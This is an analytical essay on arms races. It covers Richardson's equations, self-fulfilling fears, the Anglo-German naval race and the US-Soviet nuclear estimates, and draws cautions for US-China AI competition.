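- dx/dt and dy/dt are the speeds at which those levels change. A positive number means that the country is arming, and a negative one that it is disarming.
- k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. If k is high, the country with arms x responds sharply to y.
- a and b measure restraint, mainly the burden of paying for the arms a country already has.
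- g and h stand for grievances and ambitions, everything that would lead a country to arm even if its rival had no weapons.

If all the reactions and restraints are positive, the race settles only when the product of the two countries' restraints, ab, exceeds the product of their reactions, kl. If one country adds one unit of arms and keeps it, the other eventually adds l/b units in response, and the first then adds k/a units for each of those. One full round of reactions therefore multiplies the original unit by kl/ab. The rounds get smaller and the race settles if this ratio is less than one, but they get larger if it is more than one.

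Two identical countries with a = b = 1 and g = h = 10 would each settle at 10 units of arms if they had no rival. If k = l = 0.5, both settle at 20. If k = l = 0.9, both settle at 100, and each holds 90 of those units only because of the other.

If each country overestimates the other's arms by 20 per cent, a reaction of 0.9 to the estimated arms equals a reaction of 1.08 to the real ones. Then kl is about 1.17, which is more than ab, so there is no settling point. The table shows all these cases, and one in which only one side makes the error. Both countries start with no arms, and time is measured in years.

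| Case | k and l | Arms after 2 years | Arms after 10 years | Settling point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild reactions | 0.5 and 0.5 | 13 each | 20 each | 20 each |
| Strong reactions | 0.9 and 0.9 | 18 each | 63 each | 100 each |
| One side overestimates by 20% | 1.08 and 0.9 | 20 and 19 | 97 and 89 | 743 and 679 |
| Both sides overestimate by 20% | 1.08 and 1.08 | 22 each | 153 each | None |

Misjudging a rival does the most harm when reactions are already strong. If reactions are mild, the settling point would rise only from 20 to 25 even if both sides made the same error. If they are strong, an error by one side alone raises it about sevenfold, and the country that sees its rival accurately also has to spend more. After two years, the three lower rows of the table look almost the same, so a few years of data on AI spending could not show whether a race will settle.

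Resolving grievances and correcting overestimates also have different effects. If the two countries with strong reactions resolved half their grievances, so that g and h fell from 10 to 5, they would level off at 50 instead of 100. If both were overestimating by 20 per cent, the same reduction in grievances would slow the race but not stop it, because g and h don't affect whether the race levels off. Strong reactions can also lead to disarmament. If goodwill made g and h −10 while k and l were 1.08, two countries that both started below 125 would keep disarming.

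Jervis says that Richardson's theory fits the years before 1914 well, but nobody in the theory plans ahead, negotiates or changes their mind. Richardson said that his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. As long as k and l are positive, more arms on one side always lead to more on the other. In the deterrence model, a country gives up when faced with superior strength, which would require a negative k or l. Because the standard equations assume a spiral, one can't use them to test the spiral model against the deterrence model.

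The equations also include no point at which war breaks out, and their only limit on what a country can afford is the steady drag of a and b. That drag may be weak for AI because a data centre, unlike a battleship, can earn money. A country or company that already has many data centres may therefore find it easier to build more. If AI paid for itself completely, a and b would be zero and even a slight reaction would keep the race going. Competition among American companies would belong in g. AI is hard to count, so x and y have no obvious unit, which makes overestimates easy.

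### How a false fear can come true

The sociologist Robert Merton described in 1948 how a sound bank can fail because of a rumour. Depositors hear that the bank is about to collapse and rush to take out their money. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the bank does collapse. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true.

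A self-fulfilling fear is the same thing between rivals. It is a belief about a rival that was false when people formed it and becomes true because they act on it. A hypothetical case, which would work equally well with the countries reversed, has four steps:

1. False belief. American officials believe that China has a crash programme to reach superintelligence first, when it has no such programme.
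2. Precaution. The United States speeds up its own work and tries to slow China's.
3. The rival's reaction. Chinese leaders see a hostile power hurrying towards a technology that might let it dominate them, and start a crash programme.
4. Apparent confirmation. American officials discover the programme and conclude that they were right all along.

By the last step, the officials' evidence is real and their fear is accurate, and they are wrong only about the past. Merton noticed that people who start such a process will point to the outcome as proof that they were right from the beginning. Telling the officials about their original mistake no longer helps much, because a Chinese programme now exists and would be dangerous to ignore.

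A security dilemma can arise even when neither state misjudges the other. If a rival buys weapons that it could use to attack, the danger is real even if the rival has no hostile intent today, because it may have a different leader in ten years. Better information about its present intentions would then only partly solve the problem. Misjudgment can add to the dilemma when defensive and offensive weapons look alike. A state can then easily mistake a cautious rival for an aggressive one, and its reaction may make the rival aggressive.

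Some fears come true without being self-fulfilling. If Merton's bank had been insolvent before the rumour, the depositors who ran would have been right, and staying calm would only have cost them their savings. Similarly, a rival may have planned to dominate its neighbours all along. A government that fears this and arms has read the rival correctly, even if the rival then builds faster and blames the government for it. Whether the fear was accurate or self-fulfilling, the result is two heavily armed and hostile countries. To tell the two cases apart, one needs to know what the rival planned before the government armed, and what it would have done if the government had not.

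One could check whether a rumour about a bank was true when it started by looking at the bank's accounts from the day before. The nearest equivalent for a rival government is a record of its plans and private discussions, which it usually keeps secret for decades. Until it releases that record, its own explanation is weak evidence, because a frightened country and an aggressive one would both say they were only responding. If a rival did plan to attack and firmness deterred it, people may later remember the fear as groundless because no attack came.

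## The British-German naval rivalry, 1898-1914

Historians can study what Britain and Germany each planned during their naval race, because the archives have been open for decades. They can compare, for example, what British officials feared in 1909 with what German shipyards were building that year.

Britain had the largest navy in the world and relied on it to protect its food imports. In 1900 about 58 per cent of the calories its people consumed came from overseas, so an enemy that controlled the surrounding seas could have starved the country without invading. British governments therefore kept to a "two-power standard", a navy at least as strong as the next two combined. Through the 1890s they had France and Russia in mind.

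### Tirpitz's navy laws

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz took charge of Germany's Imperial Naval Office in 1897 and persuaded the Reichstag, the German parliament, to fix the size of the fleet by law. This meant he did not have to argue for each ship separately, but it also let the British see what Germany intended to build for years ahead.

| Law | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| 1898 | 19 battleships, 7 of them still to be built |
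| 1900 | 38 battleships |
| 1906 | Six more large cruisers, with three large ships to be started each year |
| 1908 | Four large ships a year for four years |
| 1912 | 41 battleships |

The 1908 law required the navy to replace battleships after 20 years instead of 25, which brought forward the orders for new ones without changing the authorised size of the fleet. World History Encyclopedia's *The Anglo-German Arms Race* gives Tirpitz's secret target as 60 battleships by 1920. The target was not much of a secret, because the 41 battleships and 18 large cruisers in the 1912 law add up to 59.

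Tirpitz aimed to have two German capital ships (battleships and large cruisers) for every three British ones, according to the historian Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). Under his "risk theory", a fleet of that size could protect Germany even if Britain could defeat it, because Britain would lose so many ships that another naval power could then defeat the rest of its fleet. Tirpitz expected British ministers to foresee this, avoid war and give Germany what it wanted overseas.

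The theory depended on a third navy hostile to Britain, and by 1907 there was no obvious candidate. Britain had allied with Japan in 1902 and reached agreements with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, and Japan had destroyed most of the Russian fleet in 1905. Admiral John Fisher, the professional head of the Royal Navy from 1904, also brought battleships home from the Mediterranean and China. The plan also had a dangerous middle stage, when the German fleet would be large enough to alarm Britain but too small to deter it. German leaders feared a surprise British attack on the fleet in harbour, like the one on Copenhagen in 1807.

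### HMS *Dreadnought*

Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with ten 12-inch guns, in February 1906. The battleships Germany was laying down in 1905 carried only four guns of comparable size, according to Hansard (1909), the record of British parliamentary debates. The yearbook *Jane's Fighting Ships* rated the new ship as equal to two or three ordinary battleships. People soon called every ship of this type a dreadnought, and counted only dreadnoughts when they argued about the balance of power.

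This devalued Britain's fleet most, because Britain had the most older battleships, while both countries started the new class from almost nothing. In July 1909 Reginald McKenna, First Lord of the Admiralty and the minister responsible for the navy, told the Commons that Germany had provided for 14 large armoured ships since 1905 and Britain for 12, according to Hansard. Britain was used to outnumbering its next two rivals, but it had fallen behind one of them, Germany, in new orders.

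Fisher's defenders reply that other navies would soon have built such a ship, so Britain did better to be first. That may be right, but the *Dreadnought* also made Germany spend more. Tirpitz heard of the British plans early in 1905 and decided by the autumn to match them. His 1906 bill raised spending by 35 per cent over the 1900 law.

Britain then slowed its shipbuilding. A Liberal government that wanted money for social reform ordered only two dreadnoughts in 1908, the year Germany went up to four large ships. The Spectator (1909) reported a complaint by Arthur Balfour, the leader of the Conservative opposition, that ministers had cut the programme because of the peace conference at The Hague while Germany spent "immense sums" on machinery and docks. Under the spiral model, restraint by one side should calm the other, but here it did not. However, the Reichstag had passed Tirpitz's new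 law by March 1908, so he had little time to respond to British restraint even if he had wanted to.

### The scare of 1909

In August 1908 Fisher passed on a report that Germany would start an extra dreadnought to make use of idle shipyards. Two months later a Berlin newspaper reported that the navy had already assigned two battleships from the 1909 programme, about six months early. Matthew Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* traces what the Admiralty learned next. The British naval attaché in Berlin confirmed the early orders. In February 1909 Trevor Dawson, an executive at the arms firm Vickers, went to the Schichau shipyard in Danzig. The yard refused to admit him, so he walked out on the ice in front of it and saw a large battleship under construction weeks before the contract was due. Dawson also reported that the arms maker Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of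 nickel, used in armour and heavy guns, for the second half of 1909. The main British arms firms together used about that much in a year.

The Admiralty reasoned that ships begun early would be finished early. Britain expected to have 18 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, a comfortable lead over the 13 in Germany's published programme but not over the higher estimates then circulating.

| Basis of the figure | German dreadnoughts by spring 1912 |
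|---|---|
| Germany's own statement | 13 |
| Admiralty, if ships begun early were finished early | 17 |
| Admiralty, if Germany also began the next year's ships early | 21 |
| Balfour | 25 |
| Actual number | 10 |

McKenna presented the government's case to the Commons on 16 March 1909 and admitted that nobody in Britain knew how fast the Germans were building. The Spectator found the official forecasts "so confused and so tentative" that it declined to discuss them. The cabinet had already compromised on four dreadnoughts at once and four more if necessary. The Conservative MP George Wyndham answered with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", which spread through the music halls, according to Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, a page by campaigners against the arms trade. In July the Commons approved the other four by 290 votes to 98.

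The forecasts were badly wrong. Seligmann counts ten German dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912, and Arming All Sides counts nine in March, perhaps because the two counts are a few weeks apart. According to Hansard (1910), McKenna had already told the Commons in March 1910 that Germany had only 13 such ships built or building and had apparently not yet ordered the next four. Britain still went ahead with all eight of its ships.

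Most of the raw intelligence was accurate. At the end of March 1909 Tirpitz admitted to the Reichstag that his office had promised two contracts early. He said he did this to get a better price, and that the shipbuilder Schichau had started work to avoid dismissing men. He still expected the ships 36 months after the official contract date of 1 April 1909. Germany needed 36 to 40 months to complete a large warship, but the director of British naval intelligence thought it could finish one in little more than two years. He had also estimated that Germany could start eight or nine battleships a year, compared with a British maximum of six.

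Seligmann suggests that this error arose because British visitors judged the German industry by its large, well-run shipyards and gun factories. They did not see the delays that limited the pace of construction. A monopoly delivered armour plate late, and the German navy held up its own ships with design changes and slow inspections.

Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the Commons that he had informed Germany of Britain's suspicions in January and received a "quite definite declaration" that Germany would have 13 dreadnoughts in 1912, according to a report in New Zealand's newspaper archive, Papers Past. Even that figure turned out to be too high. But Tirpitz had been ordering ships early after denying it, and the Admiralty no longer believed him about completion dates either, with Fisher writing that "we must have a large margin against lying!"

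### Who wanted the alarm?

In the popular account, H. H. Mulliner, managing director of the Coventry Ordnance Works, created the scare. He had a motive, because his firm had invested in a plant for heavy guns that stood idle. McKenna told the Commons in April 1909 that the Admiralty had until then bought its 12-inch gun mountings only from Vickers and the Elswick works (Hansard). Mulliner began warning officials in May 1906 that Krupp was expanding. He put his case to ministers at 10 Downing Street on 3 March 1909, and Arming All Sides notes that the government published a naval budget £2.8 million higher only ten days later.

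The dates do not support so large a role. The admirals on the Admiralty's board signed a joint warning on 15 January, and the cabinet reached its compromise in February. Seligmann also found that the Admiralty knew about Krupp's expansion in 1905, before Mulliner first wrote, and that the navy's Controller, Captain Henry Jackson, answered Mulliner's 1906 letter by asking for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source". According to Hansard, an MP was still asking the government in July 1909 to find orders for the idle Coventry works.

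Seligmann takes this as a sign that the Admiralty was good at filtering out interested parties, which seems generous. It instead trusted Dawson, who worked for Vickers, a firm that already sold the Admiralty the mountings Mulliner wanted to sell. Dawson was a former naval officer, and events confirmed the early start he reported, but his employer stood to gain at least as much from a larger fleet. *Armaments Firms, the State* describes how the Admiralty and the big arms firms collaborated more closely in the years before the war. The industry was so small that officials who wanted expert knowledge of German yards could hardly avoid people with a commercial interest.

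The press and the Navy League, which lobbied for a larger fleet, had more influence on how many ships Britain built than on why the Admiralty was worried. They joined the Conservatives in demanding eight ships when senior ministers such as David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill wanted fewer. Bönker adds that the navy leagues of both countries, with their fleet reviews and ship launches, made support for a strong navy part of patriotism. A minister who proposed fewer ships could then look disloyal as well as mistaken.

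The admirals were probably sincere in 1909. The historian Nicholas Lambert takes a harsher view, writing that the pre-war Admiralty in general "exploited public perceptions of a challenge for political and budgetary advantage", but the evidence for 1909 is against him. McKenna had built his career on cutting military spending, and he risked it by threatening to resign over the eight ships. A private letter from one admiral to another gives the same forecasts of 17 and 21 that the government used in public, and an internal document of 1913 still recorded the early contracts as fact. But the admirals stood to get the ships, and they had little reason to look hard for an innocent explanation, although Fisher had passed one on in August 1908.

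The scare was not self-fulfilling, because Germany kept to the building rate set by its 1908 law and did not speed up in reply to the eight British ships. Its 1912 increase followed a separate humiliation, when it had to back down in a dispute over Morocco. The mistake cost Britain mainly money. McKenna described his March 1910 budget as a "gigantic total" of £40.6 million, according to Hansard.

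### The failed attempts at a limit

Both governments had reasons to want an agreement. Germany's national debt had doubled between 1900 and 1908, and the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted better relations with Britain and more money for the army. Britain was paying for ships of "ever-increasing size and cost" (Hansard, *Navy Estimates 1912–13*).

In February 1912 Richard Haldane, the British war secretary, spent two days in Berlin. The British wanted Germany to cut its building programme substantially, while the Germans wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a future European war and to support their claims to more colonies. Britain already had the naval superiority that Germany was offering to recognise, and a promise of neutrality might have left France to fight alone. Tirpitz opposed any reduction and had the emperor's support, so Bethmann Hollweg could not have conceded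 much. The talks failed, and the Reichstag passed the new navy law that spring.

Churchill, by then First Lord of the Admiralty, proposed a "naval holiday", a year in which neither country would start any battleships. This would have saved both countries money but also preserved Britain's lead. Arming All Sides reports that Tirpitz called it "another dishonest British manoeuvre, like the Mulliner scare". That scare, a false alarm in 1909, had given him a reason, or at least an excuse, to distrust a British offer three years later.

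Bönker thinks the negotiations never had a chance, because neither side would accept a disadvantage and Britain wanted a limit mainly as a cheaper way to stay ahead. He regards the later talk of naval holidays as propaganda. Shipyards and arms firms in both countries would have suffered from any real cut, and they had supporters in politics and the press.

A headline in Papers Past's *The Navy* mentions a more modest proposal in 1909, that the two countries exchange their building programmes. Exchanging programmes would not have settled the argument over the German ships. In 1910 an MP asked whether British information agreed with Germany's official completion dates. McKenna replied that nothing could confirm or contradict a statement about 1911 or 1912, and that "we have to accept the official dates", according to Hansard. Regular visits to the shipyards would have helped more, since visitors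 could have seen how much of each hull had been built.

### Did the race help to cause the war?

Britain entered the First World War with 45 dreadnoughts in service or under construction, and Germany with 26. Germany's total was 58 per cent of Britain's, short of the two-thirds that Tirpitz wanted. Bönker thinks the outcome was clear almost as soon as the open race began, and that Germany's naval leaders were slow to admit it. From 1912 Germany gave priority to its army because it feared the growing Russian army.

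The naval rivalry was most intense between 1908 and 1912, and by 1914 diplomats had learned to set it aside. This timing is evidence against the view that the naval race led directly to the war. The July 1914 crisis began with an assassination in Sarajevo and grew as the continental powers mobilised their armies. Bönker concludes that the race did not cause the decision for war.

He still thinks the naval race contributed to the war. It had made Britain and Germany distrust each other, which left less room for diplomacy. Losing the race added to a panic among German leaders that their country would soon stop being a world power, and this made them more willing to gamble in 1914. In Britain, memories of the German naval challenge influenced the decision to fight after Germany invaded Belgium and France. But Britain might well have fought even if Tirpitz had not built up the German fleet, so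 it is hard to say how much the race affected that decision.

Historians also disagree about how much Germany mattered to the Royal Navy. Paul Kennedy, in his 1980 history of the rivalry, considered the German challenge serious and linked it to Germany's economic rise and its ambition to be a world power. Jon Sumida and Lambert instead emphasised tight budgets, new technology and the defence of a worldwide empire against several possible enemies. Their case is strongest for the years up to about 1906, when even Bönker thinks France and Russia counted for more in British planning. It is weaker after the German law of 1908. *Surpassing the German Challenge* (Seligmann and Epkenhans, 2024) describes 1908 as the start of an extremely tense period between the two countries, and the Admiralty's files for 1909 discuss Germany extensively.

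### How AI compares

| | Naval race | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leader and challenger | Britain led, Germany grew quickly | The United States leads in frontier models, China is close behind |
| New generation | The *Dreadnought* devalued older fleets | New models can outdate earlier ones within months |
| Gains from alarm | Arms firms, admirals, the opposition | AI companies that sell to governments, among others |
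| Counting | Finished ships visible, future ones announced by law | No agreed unit, and developers can keep models private |
| Buyers | Navies | Mostly businesses and consumers |
| Civilian use | None | Most of its uses |
| Danger to the owner | Cost, and the rival's reaction | The same, and possibly loss of control |

Britain, the leading naval power, feared that Germany would overtake it, while Germany feared an attack before its own fleet was ready. Britain's naval lead in 1912 reassured London but contributed to the sense of decline in Berlin. The American and Chinese governments could easily be in the same position over AI, and a step that calms one may frighten the other.

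The *Dreadnought* is a less alarming precedent for a leader than it first seems. Britain's old ships lost much of their value in 1906, but Britain kept the shipyards, gun makers and ability to raise taxes that helped it win the new race as well. The closest equivalents in AI are chips, data centres and skilled people, which remain useful for training the next model. If a new generation of AI needed far fewer of these, the leader would lose much more than Britain did.

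James Lewis wrote for CEPA that battleships were easier to count than AI, which is true of finished ships. But the quarrel in 1909 was over German ships that would not be ready for three years, and the British had to guess their number from factories, nickel and rumour. Anyone who estimates a rival's future AI from its data centres faces the same difficulty and may also miss the slowest part of the process. The British could check their forecast by counting German ships in 1912, but a forecast about AI might never be checked if the rival keeps its model secret.

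Fear of Germany quickly increased British naval shipbuilding because the government was the customer. It ordered two dreadnoughts one year and eight the next. Governments have less control over how much AI companies build, because most of those companies' customers are outside government. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore slow AI development less directly than a naval holiday would have slowed shipbuilding, unless it also bound the companies.

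Commentators often cite the naval race as evidence that such rivalries drift into war unless the rivals can manage a crisis. Modern Diplomacy's *Lessons from a Naval Arms Race* applies this argument to the American and Chinese navies, and blames the war of 1914 on the lack of an "off-ramp". The case is poor evidence for better crisis channels, though they may still be worth having. The war did not begin with an incident at sea, and Bönker puts much of the blame on deliberate German brinkmanship.

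The opposite lesson, that a leader must keep building, has more support. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy* warns against assuming that an advantage over a weaker but determined rival will last, and Britain's slow year of 1908 left it little margin for error. Britain then outbuilt Germany, which gave up trying to keep pace. But Germany was also paying for the largest army in western Europe and struggled to raise new taxes, and China does not obviously have an equivalent burden. British success at sea also did not prevent the war.

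Mulliner exaggerated and hoped to profit, but the Admiralty had real evidence and misread it. The history therefore gives little support to the idea that the people who profit from such fears simply invent them. It would be a mistake to dismiss a warning about Chinese or American AI only because a company repeats it, or to accept the worst interpretation because the underlying facts are true.

Britain's decision to build the eight ships as a precaution is the part of the analogy that applies least to AI. Planning for the worst was reasonable because the ships might save the country if the fear of Germany was right, and if it was wrong, Britain had wasted some money and annoyed a rival but still had eight useful warships. Building more battleships, or building them faster, did not risk the navy losing control of them. If hurried AI development does carry that risk, an unnecessary response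 to a rival could endanger the country that makes it, and planning for the worst about the rival is no longer the cautious choice.

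## The nuclear build-up and the mistaken estimates behind it

The United States built the first atomic bombs because scientists feared that Nazi Germany would build them first, but Germany had by then given up trying. Over the next two decades, American officials twice more prepared for weapons that their rival, now the Soviet Union, did not have. Later they failed to foresee weapons that it built.

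### The German bomb project

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried to keep the idea secret because he saw that it might lead to a bomb. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. In August 1939 Szilard helped write a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs might now be possible. He had some reason to suspect Germany, which had many of the best physicists in the field and had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized.

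In October 1941 Roosevelt approved the atomic bomb programme that became the Manhattan Project. It cost about 0.4 per cent of America's national output in its peak year. In June 1942, before most of the money was spent, the German leadership decided against a similar effort, which left the Americans without a rival in the race. German physicists and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the workers and materials.

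The physicist Joseph Rotblat learned this in late 1944, while working on the bomb at Los Alamos. He had already begun to suspect that the Germans were not ahead, because the Americans were taking so long. He asked to leave, and was the only scientist to resign for that reason, although others had much the same information. The project tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By then it had other purposes, mainly the war with Japan.

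It is hard to call the original decision a mistake, because a German monopoly on the bomb would have been a catastrophe and nobody in 1941 could rule it out. The mistake came later, when almost nobody involved reconsidered the project once that reason for it had disappeared.

The American bomb also spurred the Soviet Union to become a nuclear rival. In July 1945 Szilard and about 70 colleagues warned in a petition that an uncontrolled competition would put American cities in "continuous danger of sudden annihilation". Stalin ordered a crash programme after Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union, helped by spies inside the Manhattan Project, tested a bomb in 1949. This resembles a self-fulfilling fear, except that the bomb the Americans had feared was Germany's. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, thinks that an American "Manhattan Project" for AGI, which a congressional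 commission has proposed, could draw China into a race in the same way.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In July 1955 the Soviet air force displayed its new M-4 bomber at an air show in Moscow. Foreign observers counted more than two dozen, but the pilots had apparently flown some aircraft past twice. In the mid-1950s, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built up its own fleet to more than 2,500 bombers. The Soviet Union had about 30 M-4s in 1956 and built only 93 in total. The M-4 also lacked the range to attack the United States and return. American U-2 spy planes began flying over Soviet airfields in the summer of 1956 and found far fewer bombers than estimated.

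By the time intelligence estimates no longer showed this "bomber gap", officials were worrying about missiles. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a warhead to another continent in about half an hour. In October a rocket of the same type put the Sputnik satellite into orbit. Two American ICBM tests failed that year. In November the Gaither Report, a secret committee report to President Eisenhower, warned of a "missile gap". The following summer the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961 and thousands later in the decade. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, added to the alarm by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages".

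Specialists feared a surprise attack. American bombers stood on a limited number of airfields, so a few hundred missiles might destroy most of them before they took off. Albert Wohlstetter was a strategist at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, he argued that a country deters an attack by being able to strike back after being hit first, not by matching its enemy's weapons. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, worked 70-hour weeks on the problem. He did not join the institute's generous pension scheme because he did not expect to live long enough to collect.

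John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force and the CIA had made different estimates of the balance, although he did not understand this until later. American satellites had begun to photograph the Soviet Union, and in 1961 a new intelligence estimate lowered the number of Soviet ICBMs to a handful. Ellsberg remembered the number as four, all at one site, when the United States had about 40.

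Ellsberg saw this as evidence of Soviet restraint as well as of a mistaken forecast. The Soviet Union had had three years in which it could have built enough missiles for a surprise attack, and it had not tried. By the reasoning of Andrew Kydd's model, this restraint should have greatly reduced American fears. But the evidence was weaker than Ellsberg thought. Soviet planners had spent their money on shorter-range missiles for a war in Europe, so their restraint towards the United States did not show that West Berlin was safe. *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter, 1974) points out that American forecasters underestimated these shorter-range missiles by roughly as much as they overestimated the ICBMs.

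The new estimate did not stop the American build-up. In December 1962, more than a year later, McNamara told Kennedy to take whatever number of weapons seemed necessary and "double it and buy it", according to the transcript in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs, 656 missiles on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. In *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), McNamara calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The American forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200 warheads.

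Correcting the error in public was risky too. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, said in a speech that the United States was well ahead. The accurate count had reassured Washington, but Khrushchev now knew that his bluff had failed, just after he had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin. A year later he put medium-range missiles in Cuba, in part to make up for the long-range ones he lacked.

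### Belfield's warning about AI

Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, compares Szilard and Ellsberg to people who work on AI today. Both men were brilliant, sincere and afraid of nuclear war, and both helped speed up an arms race in which the opponent was not competing. Belfield fears that AI researchers will likewise convince themselves that a rival has, say, more than a one in ten chance of reaching AGI first. They might then push their government into a crash programme and speed up a dangerous technology needlessly. He and a co-author make this argument to officials in *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*. They borrow the term "suboptimal arming" from the political scientist Charles Glaser, who uses it for a build-up poorly matched to the dangers a state faces.

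Belfield advises experts to make sure that the rival is really racing, to be wary of secrecy, and not to give up their influence too easily. Secrecy prolonged both of the false fears he describes. Security officials pressed Rotblat to hide his reasons for leaving Los Alamos, and the government classified the 1961 estimate so highly that few of the people who had planned around the missile gap could read it.

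He picked his cases because the fears in them were false, so they can't show how often such fears are false. His first piece of advice would have helped a great deal in 1944, but it would have been of little use in 1939, when Szilard couldn't have known what German officials would decide three years later. This suggests a more practical rule for AI, that anyone who starts a crash programme out of fear of a rival should say beforehand what evidence would end it and appoint someone outside the programme to look for it.

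### Did each side build because the other did?

The two countries' total stocks of nuclear warheads, including short-range ones, changed as follows. The American figures come from declassified government records, and the Soviet ones are outside estimates.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 300 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,400 | 200 |
| 1960 | 19,000 | 1,600 |
| 1965 | 31,000 | 6,000 |
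| 1970 | 26,000 | 12,000 |
| 1980 | 24,000 | 30,000 |
| 1985 | 23,000 | 39,000 |

The American stockpile grew about eightfold between 1955 and 1960. Officials feared they were falling behind during this period, although the United States already had roughly twelve times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. The American stockpile shrank after the mid-1960s, while the Soviet stockpile kept growing for another 20 years. Richardson's equations do not easily explain why one stockpile would shrink for so long while the other grew.

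By September 1967 McNamara regretted the build-up he had overseen. In a speech to journalists, he said that a build-up by one side, or even a potential one, would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", whatever either of them intended. He called this the "action-reaction phenomenon". It arises because missiles take years to build, so a government has to plan for what its rival may have by the time its own are ready. McNamara said that security depends on assuming "a worst plausible case". If both governments do so, the extra missiles that one buys as insurance become part of the worst case that the other must plan for.

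His main example was missile defence. If the United States built a heavy anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, he expected the Soviet Union to add enough offensive missiles to cancel it out. He then announced a lighter system intended to defend against China (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). He had already made his argument about missile defence to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit that June. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused".

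Wohlstetter thought the theory was wrong about the facts. He collected all 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers in the defence secretary's annual statements to Congress from 1962 to 1971, and compared them with what the Soviet Union had deployed by the dates they covered. Each forecast gave a high and a low figure. If American officials habitually exaggerated, the middle of the range should usually have been too high, but it was too high only twice, and even the high figure was too low in 42 cases. On average, the middle forecast for ICBMs was 67 per cent of the real number, and the increase in missiles beyond those already visible was about three times what officials had predicted.

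Wohlstetter attributes some of these underestimates to embarrassment over the missile gap, which encouraged forecasters to err in the other direction. Forecasters also assumed that Soviet leaders thought as they did. Many American strategists believed that a couple of hundred missiles were enough to destroy an enemy's cities and therefore to deter it, and in 1965 McNamara saw no sign that the Soviet Union wanted a force as large as America's. Between October 1966 and October 1967, the number of Soviet ICBM launchers rose from 340 to 720. When construction paused, perhaps because of bad weather or a new model, commentators announced that the programme was tapering off.

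Wohlstetter's result is striking, but the same office made all 51 forecasts over a single decade and kept missing the same build-up, so they are not independent tests. His series also begins just after the missile gap, and it counts launchers and aircraft, not warheads. In the 1970s, American forecasters instead overestimated the Soviet build-up, according to Pavel Podvig in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). Some expected the Soviet Union to have as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. At the time, it had roughly caught up with America's 2,200 and was adding about 500 a year, a rate that would have produced only half as many. On his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2008), Podvig says that the much-discussed "window of vulnerability", in which Soviet missiles could have destroyed America's in their silos, never existed.

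| What Americans estimated | Estimate | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a Soviet atomic bomb | About ten years | Four years after Hiroshima | Too low a threat |
| Long-range bombers, mid-1950s | Hundreds | About 30 M-4s in 1956 | Too high |
| ICBMs by 1960-61 | Several hundred | Four, by Ellsberg's account | Too high |
| Shorter-range missiles by 1963 | Far fewer than were built | Error about as large as for ICBMs | Too low |
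| ICBMs, forecasts of 1962-71 | Two-thirds of the real number on average | Steep, steady growth | Too low |
| ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s | Up to 14,000 | About 7,000 at the mid-1970s rate | Too high |

Wohlstetter thought officials "sometimes overestimate, and sometimes underestimate, and sometimes even get it right", and the table supports his view. A government that has just been caught exaggerating one threat may therefore miss the next, because its past errors are a poor guide to the direction of later ones.

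Wohlstetter's second objection, in *Rivals, But No "Race"* (1974), is to McNamara's logic. He argues that an overestimate need not make anyone build more, since a large enough threat can make a response look pointless. McNamara himself rejected a heavy missile defence because he expected the Soviet Union to overwhelm it. In the early 1950s, by contrast, the United States spent heavily on air defences because its experts had underestimated how soon Soviet missiles would make them obsolete. Budgets also set limits. In a scenario from a 1958 National Planning Association study, each side builds missiles to destroy the other's, until the West needs half a million of them. Wohlstetter observes that these would have cost more than America's national income, and that any government would have found better uses for the money long before. American spending on strategic forces had in fact fallen since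 1961.

Harold Brown, defence secretary under Jimmy Carter, told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) takes his remark as evidence that American restraint achieves nothing, and finds no case in which one country held back and the other did the same. But in a well-known case from September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most of America's short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar cuts within days. Trachtenberg and his co-authors work for an institute that favours nuclear modernisation, and they relied partly on interviews with officials who had run American programmes and were likely to be sceptical of restraint.

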